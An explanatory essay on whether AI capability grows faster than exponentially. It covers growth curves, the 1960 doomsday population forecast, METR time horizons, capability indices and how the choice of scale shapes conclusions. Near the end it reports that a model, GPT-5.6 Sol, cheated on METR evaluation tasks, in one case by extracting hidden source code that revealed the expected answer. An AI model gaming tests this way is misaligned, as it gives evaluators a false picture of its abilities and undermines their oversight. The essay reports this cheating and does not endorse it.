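# Whether AI capability and adoption grow faster than exponentially

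## Growth curves and measures of AI capability

Few people dispute that artificial intelligence (AI) systems become more capable with each generation, or that more people and firms use them each year, but they disagree about the shape of this growth. Capability and use might rise by a steady percentage each year, which is exponential growth. The percentage might keep rising, which is faster-than-exponential, or superexponential, growth. Or the rise so far might be the early part of a curve that will level off. These possibilities can look alike for years and then diverge very quickly, so a forecast for 2030, or a judgement about how long governments have to react, depends heavily on which of them is correct.

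Much of the argument is confused before anyone looks at data, because people call any fast growth "exponential" and because capability, unlike population or revenue, has no natural unit.

### The curves

A quantity's growth rate is the percentage by which it rises per unit of time, and its doubling time is how long it takes to double. Both are easiest to see on a logarithmic chart, where equal distances up the vertical axis represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. The steepness of the line shows the growth rate. In the table below, y is the quantity, t is time, and the other letters are positive constants.

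| Curve | Formula | Growth rate | On a logarithmic chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bt | b/y, falling as y rises | Climbs ever more gently |
| Exponential | y = a·e^(gt) | g, constant | Straight line |
| Double-exponential | y = a·e^(b·e^(ct)) | bc·e^(ct), rising exponentially | Bends upward indefinitely |
| Hyperbolic | y = K/(t₀ − t)^k | k/(t₀ − t), rising without limit as t nears t₀ | Bends upward towards a vertical wall at t₀ |
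| Logistic | y = L/(1 + e^(−g(t − m))) | g(1 − y/L), falling towards zero | Almost straight, then flattens under the ceiling L |

Linear growth adds the same amount each year, and exponential growth adds the same percentage. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on where AI might go after it matches humans, describes hyperbolic growth as growth whose rate increases with the quantity that is growing. If the growth rate is proportional to the quantity, doubling the quantity doubles the rate and halves the doubling time. Double-exponential growth has weaker feedback because its rate rises only with the logarithm of the quantity. It still eventually exceeds any exponential but, unlike hyperbolic growth, stays finite at every date.

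If a quantity doubles every 4 months, a pace within the range that researchers have measured for AI, it doubles ten times in 40 months and grows by a factor of 1,024. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before (4 months, then 3.6, then 3.24, and so on), infinitely many doublings fit into 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months. The first n doublings take 40 × (1 − 0.9^n) months, so after t months the quantity has grown by a factor of (40/(40 − t))^6.58. This is the hyperbolic formula from the table, and it grows without limit as t approaches 40. *AI 2027*, a much-discussed forecast from 2025, assumes that doubling times shrink in this way.

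The two paths are hard to tell apart at first. Three doublings take 12 months if the doubling time stays constant and 10.8 months if it shrinks, a difference of about five weeks. By month 26, the path with shrinking doubling times has completed ten doublings, multiplying the quantity by 1,024, while the steady path has multiplied it by about 91.

Doubling times can keep shrinking without the quantity becoming infinite at a finite date. If the nth doubling takes 4/n months (4, 2, 1.33, 1 and so on), the total time grows without limit, so the quantity is finite at every date and its growth is roughly double-exponential. It still completes ten doublings in under 12 months, far sooner than the path that diverges at month 40. Whether a curve eventually diverges is therefore little help in forecasting its growth over the next year.

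### Three claims about acceleration

When people say that AI progress is accelerating, they may mean any of three things. The mildest is that the growth rate rose once. For example, a new training method might cut the doubling time from 8 months to 4, where it then stays. On a logarithmic chart, this gives two straight segments with a kink between them, and growth is exponential along each segment. A stronger claim is that the growth rate keeps rising, so the line on the chart keeps curving upward. The strongest is that the rate rises so steeply that the quantity approaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Only the second and third claims describe faster-than-exponential growth.

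A single increase in the growth rate can be mistaken for continuing acceleration, because a smooth accelerating curve will often fit the whole record quite well. Extending that curve into the future assumes that the growth rate will keep rising, even though it rose only once in the record.

One way to test competing claims about growth is to compare how well different curves predict later data. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, fits eight curves to four measures of capability. The curves include a single straight line, an exponential, a hyperbola, and a pair of separate lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early part of the record, checked its predictions against the later part, then moved the cut-off forward and repeated the process.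 One of the four measures was already a logarithm, so an exponential curve on that measure means double-exponential growth in the underlying quantity. The main comparison looked six months ahead, which is enough to rank the curves over that period but provides little evidence about which will hold for a decade.

Levelling off is even harder to rule out. A logistic curve's growth rate is g(1 − y/L), where g is the starting rate, y is the quantity and L is its ceiling, so the rate barely changes while y is far below L. As y grows tenfold, from 1% to 10% of L, the rate falls only from 99% to 90% of g. If two logistic curves have the same starting rate but ceilings of a thousand and a million, their growth rates differ by about 1% when both quantities are at 10, which is too small a difference to detect in any real data set on AI.

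METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do, does not fit a logistic curve to its measurements. Its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR has seen no slowdown and that, with only the left side of the curve to go on, tiny differences in the data produce very different ceilings. That is a good reason not to publish a ceiling, but it isn't evidence that no ceiling exists. Genewein and colleagues expect hyperbolic growth to become an S-shaped curve too, because frictions in finite natural systems usually reduce the growth rate long before any singularity. They add that nobody knows where those frictions set in for AI.

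### The population forecast of 1960

In 1960 *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois. Their formula for the human population was a hyperbola, and it predicted that the population would become infinite on that date.

They gave a theoretical reason for the formula as well as fitting it to data. Animals that cannot communicate compete for food and space, so crowding slows their growth and gives a logistic curve. Humans can communicate and band together against nature, so more people might mean faster growth. The three therefore assumed that the growth rate rises as a power of the population N: dN/dt = a·N^(1 + 1/k). The solution is the hyperbola N = K/(t₀ − t)^k. They fitted it to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit had k = 0.99 and t₀ = 2026.87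 (13 November 2026), give or take 5.5 years. With k so close to 1, each doubling should take about half the time remaining until t₀.

The curve fit the past closely, with the estimates deviating from it by a root mean square of about 7% across almost two thousand years. The date also stayed fairly stable as the record grew. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have calculated it to within 300 years from the evidence of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

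The case is hard because population kept up with the curve for decades after publication. Stuart Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists the follow-ups in *Science*, including a 1975 piece on whether doomsday was on target and his own 1987 piece, which found population still ahead of schedule. Population was also ahead of the curve in 1994, about halfway between the paper and its predicted date, according to Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*. It departed from the curve around 2000, according to the comparison in *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page that lets readers refit the model. On the predicted date, the world had a little over eight billion people.

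The growth rate had broken from the formula much earlier. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, when the formula implied about 1.7%, and then fell. By 1994 the formula implied 3% a year, and the true rate was far below that. Population stayed above the curve for so long only because it had built up a lead in the 1950s and 1960s. The forecast would have seemed safe until the late 1990s to anyone comparing it with headcounts, but the doubling time could have revealed the break some twenty years sooner.

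The margin of 5.5 years is also suspect, because it covers only the scatter of the estimates around a hyperbola and assumes that a hyperbola is right. Even under that assumption, the date was uncertain. *End of the world in 2026?* puts infinity at about 2100, sets k to 1.17, and still matches the history reasonably well. Falling birth rates later slowed growth, and the formula had no term for them, although von Foerster and his colleagues had ended by proposing that society lower the birth rate. Population did grow faster than exponentially for a very long time, and the error was to extend the curve to the date when it becomes infinite.

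### Time horizons

Unlike population, which can be counted in people, AI capability has no natural unit. The usual measure is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, from the newsletter Second Thoughts, points out that models do very well on a new benchmark soon after its release, someone writes a harder one, and scores on the two are not comparable. A percentage score also cannot exceed 100%, so it must follow an S-shaped curve over time even if the underlying ability keeps improving without slowing.

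METR graded tasks by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. Finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. One of the longest, rewriting a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs many times faster on a graphics chip, takes eight hours.

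METR then hired skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them doing the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. METR used estimates for the 21 tasks in the original set that had no usable timing. The share of estimated lengths has since grown, with expert estimates used for 29% of the 228 tasks in the later suite, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a re-analysis by two Berkeley statisticians.

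Next the AI systems attempt the same tasks, several times each, and every run counts as a success or a failure. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to that decline:

p = σ(β·(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs for the task, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. β and h are fitted for each AI. β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so p is 50%.

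The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% success rate. An AI with h of two hours and β of 0.86 (using natural logarithms) has a 77% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 23% chance of completing an eight-hour one. Its 80% horizon is 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. That ratio is typical, as Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result substantially.

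The method calculates horizons without using release dates, which are needed only to plot the results on a chart, so it does not force the trend to be exponential. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the observed growth, though they criticise much else.

The term "time horizon" is easy to misread. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the AI works, and the AI is usually several times faster on tasks it completes. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, not the chance on each one. METR reports that GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour problems in a row still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people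 could divide them up.

An AI's time horizon also depends on which people are timed. METR times people who are as new to the task as a newly hired contractor would be. When Kwa and colleagues tested real tasks from their own code base, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. An AI with an eight-hour horizon can therefore do tasks that take a newcomer eight hours, but that might take someone familiar with the work about an hour.

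A more fundamental concern is that human time may not be a suitable measure of task difficulty for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points to simple spatial puzzles that people solve quickly and AI systems get wrong, and to work that would take people extremely long and AI systems hardly any time. Nguyen and Fithian used data to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with human time, whereas METR's formula assumes it rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task is not much harder for an AI than a two-minute one. Outside that range, METR's assumption holds fairly well. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much easier step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. This doesn't invalidate the measure, but equal ratios on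 the chart do not always represent equal amounts of progress.

The method also needs tasks that the AI fails. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. With so few failures among the hardest tasks, small modelling choices can change the estimates. METR (2026) found that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and earlier models' by less. Since May 2026, METR has labelled estimates above 16 hours unreliable on its current suite. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities were getting harder to measure. Longer tasks would help for a while,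 but in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, foxphilip doubts that horizons beyond about a year would mean much, since an AI might split almost any project into year-long pieces.

### Capability indices

A capability index infers the difficulty of tasks from AI results rather than from how long humans take. It is based on item response theory, a branch of statistics that examiners use when candidates have not all taken the same exam. A question is hard if able candidates fail it, and a candidate is able if they pass hard questions. Each estimate depends on the other, but a computer can solve for both at once if there is enough overlap in the questions that candidates answered.

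Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built the version behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Their formula for a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α·(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and α reflects how similar in difficulty the benchmark's tasks are. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With α at 1, one more unit of capability lifts the score to 73%, the next to 88% and the one after that to 95%. Equal gains in capability thus buy smaller and smaller gains in score, which is the saturation problem in miniature, and the formula corrects for it.

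An old model and a new one that share no benchmark can still be compared through a middling model, if it took an easy test with the old one and a hard test with the new one. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and kept only models with results on at least four of them. They left dates and computing budgets out of the fit, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

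The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same number to every C and D changes nothing, and neither does multiplying them all by a positive constant and dividing α by it. The ECI therefore fixes its scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations. Ten points are half the distance between those two models, but a rise from 130 to 140 isn't an 8% gain in capability, just as a day at 20 °C isn't twice as hot as one at 10 °C. A percentage growth rate for such an index has no meaning until someone decides what the points stand for.

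A single number also hides differences in what models do well. In the data of Ho and colleagues, Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The choice of benchmarks therefore affects the index, and one heavy in mathematics and coding will move with progress in those fields. Splitting one benchmark into two halves would also roughly double its weight. The method estimates difficulty least accurately for the hardest benchmarks, because hardly any model has scored well on them yet, and Ho and colleagues suspect that it overestimates how hard they are. Companies can run such an index privately on models they have not released. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, which appears in METR's *Independent Assessment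 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Effective compute

Time horizons and indices measure the outputs of AI development, while effective compute measures the inputs. It starts with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and counts improvements in algorithms as if they were additional compute. If a company triples its training compute and also finds a method that reaches the same capability with half the operations, its effective compute rises sixfold.

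Genewein and colleagues break the growth into three factors: chips that do more computation per dollar, higher spending, and more efficient algorithms. Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add when expressed as exponents, so three steady exponentials combine into one faster exponential. The total grows faster than exponentially only if the growth rate of at least one factor rises. AI that helps with AI research would most directly affect the algorithmic factor.

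Algorithmic progress is also the hardest factor to measure. Ho and colleagues model capability as C = k·log F + b, where F is training compute, k is the return on more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimate k from families of models that a developer trained with the same recipe at different sizes, then attribute to b any improvement that compute does not explain. A rise in b reduces the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of e^(Δb/k), so the estimated reduction depends strongly on k. They had only three usable families, all from Meta's Llama series, with k between 0.12 and 0.20. If b rises by 0.3, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 12 when k is 0.12, but only about 4.5 when k is 0.20.

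The formula also requires an algorithmic advance to save the same proportion of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues warn that this may be false, since a new method could save much more in a very large training run than in a small one. In that case no single multiplier exists, and "effective compute" is meaningful only for a stated size of run. Even an exact measure of effective compute would not show how capability depends on it. If capability rises in proportion to effective compute, exponential growth in effective compute produces exponential growth in capability. But if each further step in capability requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor, the same exponential growth produces only linear progress. Genewein and colleagues consider both relationships possible, along with anything in between.

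## How the choice of scale affects the answer

Whether AI capability grows linearly or exponentially depends partly on the scale, so more data alone would not settle the question. Lewis (2026), in *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis*, compares two popular charts, one showing the Epoch Capabilities Index rising in a shallow straight line and the other showing METR's time horizon curving steeply upward. Lewis argues that these are essentially the same picture with a transformed vertical axis, and that neither axis measures capability itself.

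According to one argument, "AI capability grows exponentially" has no meaning until someone names a unit. The argument assumes that most capability scores either only rank models or put an arbitrary distance between them, and that stretching the scale can turn any rising curve into any other.

### Order, distance and ratio

Measurement theorists classify scales by how freely one can change the numbers without losing information, and *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies this approach to AI. An ordinal scale, such as a league table, records only order, so any conversion that keeps the order loses no information. An interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, also records the distances between values, so one can change only the zero point and the unit. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, so one can change only the unit. Saying that progress has sped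 up requires at least an interval scale, and saying that something grows by 50% a year requires a ratio scale.

A benchmark percentage counts correct answers and isn't a ratio scale of ability, so a pupil who gets six questions out of ten right isn't 50% better at maths than one who gets four. Vaintrob's *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A model that gains 20 percentage points has solved 60 more of them, but the same gain may mean that it became much better at mathematics or that it picked up one skill that 60 similar problems happened to require. Benchmarks also differ in how much ability a given rise in score requires. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

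The index is meant to solve this problem with an interval scale. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes it as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But distances on the scale depend on the logistic function in the index's formula, under which a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as the same gain as a rise from 50% to 73%. Lewis points out that a different function, a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, fits the benchmark data just as well. The choice between the two functions affects the gaps between neighbouring models more than the broad trend. A more serious weakness is the assumption that scores on all benchmarks follow S-curves that differ only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models.

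The premise that scores are arbitrary holds for percentages and, less completely, for indices, but it fails for games. In chess, a lead of 100 points in Elo, the standard rating system, means a 64% chance of beating the other player, whatever the two ratings are. The rating reflects an underlying quantity called strength, which has a true zero. Doubling a player's strength doubles their odds against any opponent.

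The growth curve for chess programs depends on the scale used to measure them. Elo is a logarithm of strength, so roughly linear progress in Elo is also exponential progress in the odds of winning, as Ord (2026) observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. A program that gains 50 points a year raises its odds against a fixed opponent by a third each year. Outside games, however, the odds of winning do not directly measure ability. A model that beats another on 999 of 1,000 coding problems has odds of about a thousand to one, but few people would call it a thousand times better at programming.

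### Stretching one curve into another

Stretching the scale can make any continuously rising score follow any other rising curve exactly. The method is to replace each score with the other curve's value on the date the record reached that score. The most familiar example is taking logarithms, which makes exponential growth linear.

Some findings hold on any scale, because a change of scale relabels every model's score by the same rule. If one company took six months to get from model A's level to model B's and another took twelve, the first was twice as fast between those levels whatever the scale. A score that plateaus for two years on one scale also does so on every other.

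Abrupt changes of pace are also fairly robust to the choice of scale. If the slope of a record doubles overnight, it doubles on every smooth scale, because the scale stretches progress just before and just after that night by the same amount. A gradual bend is less robust, because a scale whose stretching changes gradually can create or remove it. A scale can create or hide an abrupt change only if it has a kink of its own. Lewis suspects that METR's task suite has such a kink where a set of very short tasks gives way to a separate set of longer ones, and that models happened to pass it in 2024.

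### From index points to hours

Suppose an index gains a steady 15 points a year and every 5 points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. The index grows linearly, while the horizon doubles three times a year, or every 4 months. If the index speeds up to 30 points a year, the horizon doubles every 2 months.

These numbers are close to real ones. When Epoch AI launched the index, it reported that 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling. It measures a rise of 14 points a year at the frontier since the first reasoning models in September 2024. METR's own data show a similar relationship. According to Lewis, a model's horizon roughly doubles with each additional 6 percentage points of METR's tasks it completes, so steady gains in the raw score appear as exponential growth in hours.

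The horizon is H = H₀·2^(I/5), where H₀ is the starting horizon and I is the number of index points gained. The table shows three possible paths, each starting from a horizon of one hour.

| Index points gained in years 1, 2 and 3 | Doubling time of the horizon in each year | Horizon at the end of each year |
|---|---|---|
| 15, 15, 15 | 4, 4 and 4 months | 8, 64 and 512 hours |
| 15, 30, 30 | 4, 2 and 2 months | 8, 512 and 32,768 hours |
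| 15, 12, 9 | 4, 5 and 6.7 months | 8, 42 and 147 hours |

The index works here like a logarithmic chart of the horizon, so a continuing upward bend in it means the horizon is growing faster than exponentially. An upward bend in a plain chart of hours is much weaker evidence, because it can appear even when growth is slower than exponential. In the bottom row, the index rises more slowly each year and the doubling time lengthens, yet the horizon gains 7 hours, then 34, then 105.

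All this assumes that each doubling of the time horizon takes the same number of index points. If a doubling came to need only 3 points, an index still rising by 15 points a year would correspond to a doubling every 2.4 months, so the horizon would accelerate even though the index did not. In practice, the number of points per doubling does not seem constant. Epoch AI found that the index's growth nearly doubled in 2024, from about 8 to about 15 points a year, while the time horizon's growth sped up by only 40%. The number may also change for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising with the logarithm of human time beyond the present suite, whose longest tasks take people about 30 hours.

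### Units with a meaning of their own

Some units are not arbitrary. If a unit matters in its own right, exponential growth in it matters too, whatever happens to "true" capability. Vaintrob thinks we can learn very little from the curves of most benchmarks, but is less skeptical of time horizons, the profits that AI agents earn, and how much faster people work with AI.

Human working time is a strong candidate for the scale. It has a true zero, it applies to any task, and employers pay for labour by the hour. But it is unclear whether going from one hour to two should count as the same step as going from one year to two. In hours it does not, since the longer step adds about 2,000 working hours and the shorter one adds one. Treating capability as proportional to hours also has odd consequences. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 293 minutes, less than half the 12 hours for its successor,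 Opus 4.6. Lewis notes that, by this measure, one version update was a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

Counting each doubling as an equal step avoids this result, but it also turns the exponential into a straight line. Doublings may not be equal steps either. Someone who can carry out a one-year project can already plan, learn on the job and recover from mistakes, so a two-year project might require few new abilities. But it might require several, and METR's tasks are far too short to test this.

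One reason to prefer doublings, according to Lewis, is that the time people need for a task seems to rise exponentially as it gets harder relative to their ability. An adult who could answer a times-table question in a second might need weeks with a textbook to solve an exam problem set for doctoral students in mathematics. Few people would conclude that the doctoral student is thousands of times better at maths. If so, the exponential in the METR chart comes largely from how human working time grows with difficulty, and AI ability itself may be rising roughly linearly. Lewis admits that this intuition could be wrong, since human senses also compress large differences in brightness and loudness. The case for logarithms is plausible, but the number of hours still matters to an employer who would otherwise have to pay for them.

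Economic measures don't require a definition of capability, and Lewis considers them the least bad option. What customers pay for a better model shows roughly what the improvement is worth to them, though Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, expects the price to be lower than the value because open models compete so fiercely. Revenue also rises when more people buy an unchanged model, and a slightly better product can take most of a market. Revenue could therefore grow exponentially while models improved slowly, or stagnate while they improved quickly.

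Error rates have a clear meaning and a true zero, but the same results can be expressed in several ways. Suppose an AI's error rate halves each year, from 10% to 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%. Its success rate goes from 90% to 95%, 97.5% and 98.75%, which looks like a slowdown. The average number of attempts per failure goes from 10 to 20, 40 and 80, which is exponential growth. The measure that matters depends on the job. An autopilot that fails one time in a hundred is useless, so nearly all its value comes from the last fractions of a per cent. A system that made a scientific breakthrough on one attempt in a hundred would already be transformative, and raising its success rate to 99% would matter less than reaching 1% in the first place.

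Researcher uplift, the factor by which AI tools multiply the speed of researchers, is the unit most directly related to whether AI is speeding up its own development. A factor of two means the same thing at any date. But uplift can level off while AI's ability keeps rising, because some work may not speed up. If AI cannot speed up a quarter of a researcher's work, total uplift can never exceed four, even if AI does everything else instantly. Uplift can also lag behind ability. Horizons rose from about one hour to about five over 2025 and early 2026, while METR's studies of software developers went from finding that AI slowed them down by about 20% to finding, with many caveats, a speedup of about 20%.

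### Growth over time and growth per unit of input

Even with an agreed unit, an exponential trend over time may reflect exponentially growing inputs. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* (2026), a critical essay on charts of AI progress, argues that once models are reliable enough for extra running time to improve their answers, longer time horizons might mainly mean that companies let their models run for longer. The essay cites Pencil Puzzle Bench, a set of logic puzzles on which the best-scoring model cost $8.08 per attempt, the runner-up $5.07 and a clearly weaker one $1.27.

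*Two kinds of test-time scaling* (Tillman, 2026) supports part of this criticism. It attributes the recent speed-up in general capability largely to models that use more computation while answering. But extra computation cannot be the whole explanation, even on the puzzle benchmark, where OpenAI's o1 cost $0.83 per attempt and the later GPT-5.1 scored higher at $0.28. Genewein and colleagues also cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 13 each year. That price would stay the same if companies were only buying better results with more computation, though some of the drop reflects competition between suppliers.

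Whether returns on training computation appear to diminish or increase also depends on the scale. Epoch AI (2026) finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The index has risen by 14 points a year, so each 14-point gain has come with five times as much training computation as the last, which looks like steeply diminishing returns. At one doubling per 5 points, however, a 14-point gain multiplies the time horizon by about seven. Measured in hours, output has grown faster than training computation, and returns appear to be increasing.

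Neither comparison isolates the effect of training computation, because algorithms also improved and models ran for longer over the same period. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so a sevenfold rise in the horizon is again a diminishing return on that input.

Growth over time is the relevant measure for deciding how soon to prepare for more capable AI. Growth per unit of input helps in judging how long the trend can last. If a steady gain each year requires spending several times as much as the year before, progress will slow when investors stop increasing their spending, unless better algorithms make up the difference.

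### Claims that survive a change of unit

| Claim | Scales on which it stays true |
|---|---|
| One model is better than another, or passed a milestone on a certain date | Any scale that keeps the order |
| One group of models is a certain number of months behind another | Any scale that keeps the order |
| Progress has stopped or reversed | Any scale that keeps the order |
| The pace suddenly changed by a certain factor | Any smooth scale |
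| Progress is gradually speeding up | Scales that differ only in their zero and unit |
| Growth is exponential, with a certain doubling time | Scales that differ only in their unit |
| The quantity becomes infinite at a finite date | The original scale and its logarithm, but no scale with a ceiling |

Lags in months are especially useful because they compare dates and don't require a unit of capability. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the best open-weight model in October 2026 matched the cyber capabilities that closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. Squaring the scores or taking their logarithms would not change that lag.

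A change of scale can easily remove faster-than-exponential growth. Taking a single logarithm turns double-exponential growth into ordinary exponential growth, so "AI is improving faster than exponentially" can be true of the time horizon and false of an index built from the same models. Growth towards infinity at a finite date is harder to remove because, as Ord shows, if a quantity becomes infinite on some date, so does its logarithm. But it can still disappear on a scale with a ceiling. For example, when a machine's success rate reaches 100%, its average time between failures becomes infinite, although nothing about the machine itself is infinite. Ord considers the time horizon a measure of this kind, because an infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the sorts of task that METR tests, however long they are, and an AI could achieve that while still lacking abilities that the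 tests leave out.

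## What the benchmark records show

AI capability, measured in hours of human work, has grown at least exponentially since 2019, and faster since 2024 than before. It is much harder to tell whether the growth rate is still rising. METR's time horizons are the longest relevant record, but the estimates for the last two years, which matter most, are the least precise.

### METR's record up to January 2026

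When METR first published its record in March 2025, the 50% time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every 7 months since 2019. Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential trend fitted these models with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. A linear trend and a hyperbola both fitted much worse, according to METR. That comparison stopped at March 2025, so it is a poor guide to the shape of growth since then. There were already hints, based on only six models, that horizons had been doubling every 3 to 5 months since 2024.

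In January 2026 METR re-estimated the record with a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, mostly because those 15 were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The table gives the results from METR (2026), with confidence intervals in brackets where METR published them.

| | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks that take people 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
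| Long tasks that METR timed people doing | 6 | 5 |
| Models | 33 | 14 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days, using the old estimates for the oldest models |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The widely quoted doubling time of about 4 months is 131 days, rounded. It is shorter than the earlier figure of 7 months partly because it covers a later period and partly because the tasks changed. For the same period and mostly the same models, the original tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days, so changing the tasks raised the measured growth rate since 2023 by about a quarter without any AI getting better. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%, which made the line between the old models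 and the new ones steeper.

METR considers the new suite an improvement, but thinks its tasks cover a slightly different range of difficulty and therefore track a slightly different trend. The new doubling time is within the confidence interval of the old one. Changing the software that runs the tests had less effect overall, although it noticeably changed some models' results. On the original tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's result rose from 122 minutes to 164.

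### Models near the top of the test

To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. The estimates below come from Time Horizon 1.1. The last column shows the top of each confidence interval divided by the bottom.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | 4 |
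| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes | 3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours | 3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 12 |

All but the last estimate date from January, before METR's statistical correction in March, which made growth look slightly slower.

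The estimated horizon for Opus 4.6 was double that for GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact. The interval for Opus 4.6 ranged from no improvement over Opus 4.5 to a more than twelvefold increase in horizons in two and a half months.

The raw results make the bottom of the interval hard to believe. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that, of the 19 software tasks in the suite that should take people more than 8 hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of it being below 15. By March she considered that forecast much too conservative. She also didn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

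Cheating has since become as serious a problem as the shortage of hard tasks. *The Automated Understudy*, from the newsletter Notes from the Circus, describes METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, in which the model cheated on tasks. In one case it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The lowest and highest figures are over four doublings apart, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every 4 months. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

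Cheating affects single estimates, and a change in how often models cheat can also bend the growth curve in either direction. If newer models cheat more often and testers miss some of it, measured horizons will rise faster than ability. If testers instead count every exploit as a failure, they may underrate a model that could have done the task without cheating.

### The Mythos Preview jump

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and on 8 May METR added an early version to its chart, with a time horizon of about 16 hours. The result caused alarm online. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus mentions the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who worried that the model had "broken" the graph because METR could no longer measure the limits of what AI could do.

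METR's chart doesn't make clear whether there was a jump. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February, and at one doubling every 4 months, the best model in April should have had about 17. So 16 hours is roughly in line with the existing trend. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with those tasks, so a much more capable model might have got a similar result.

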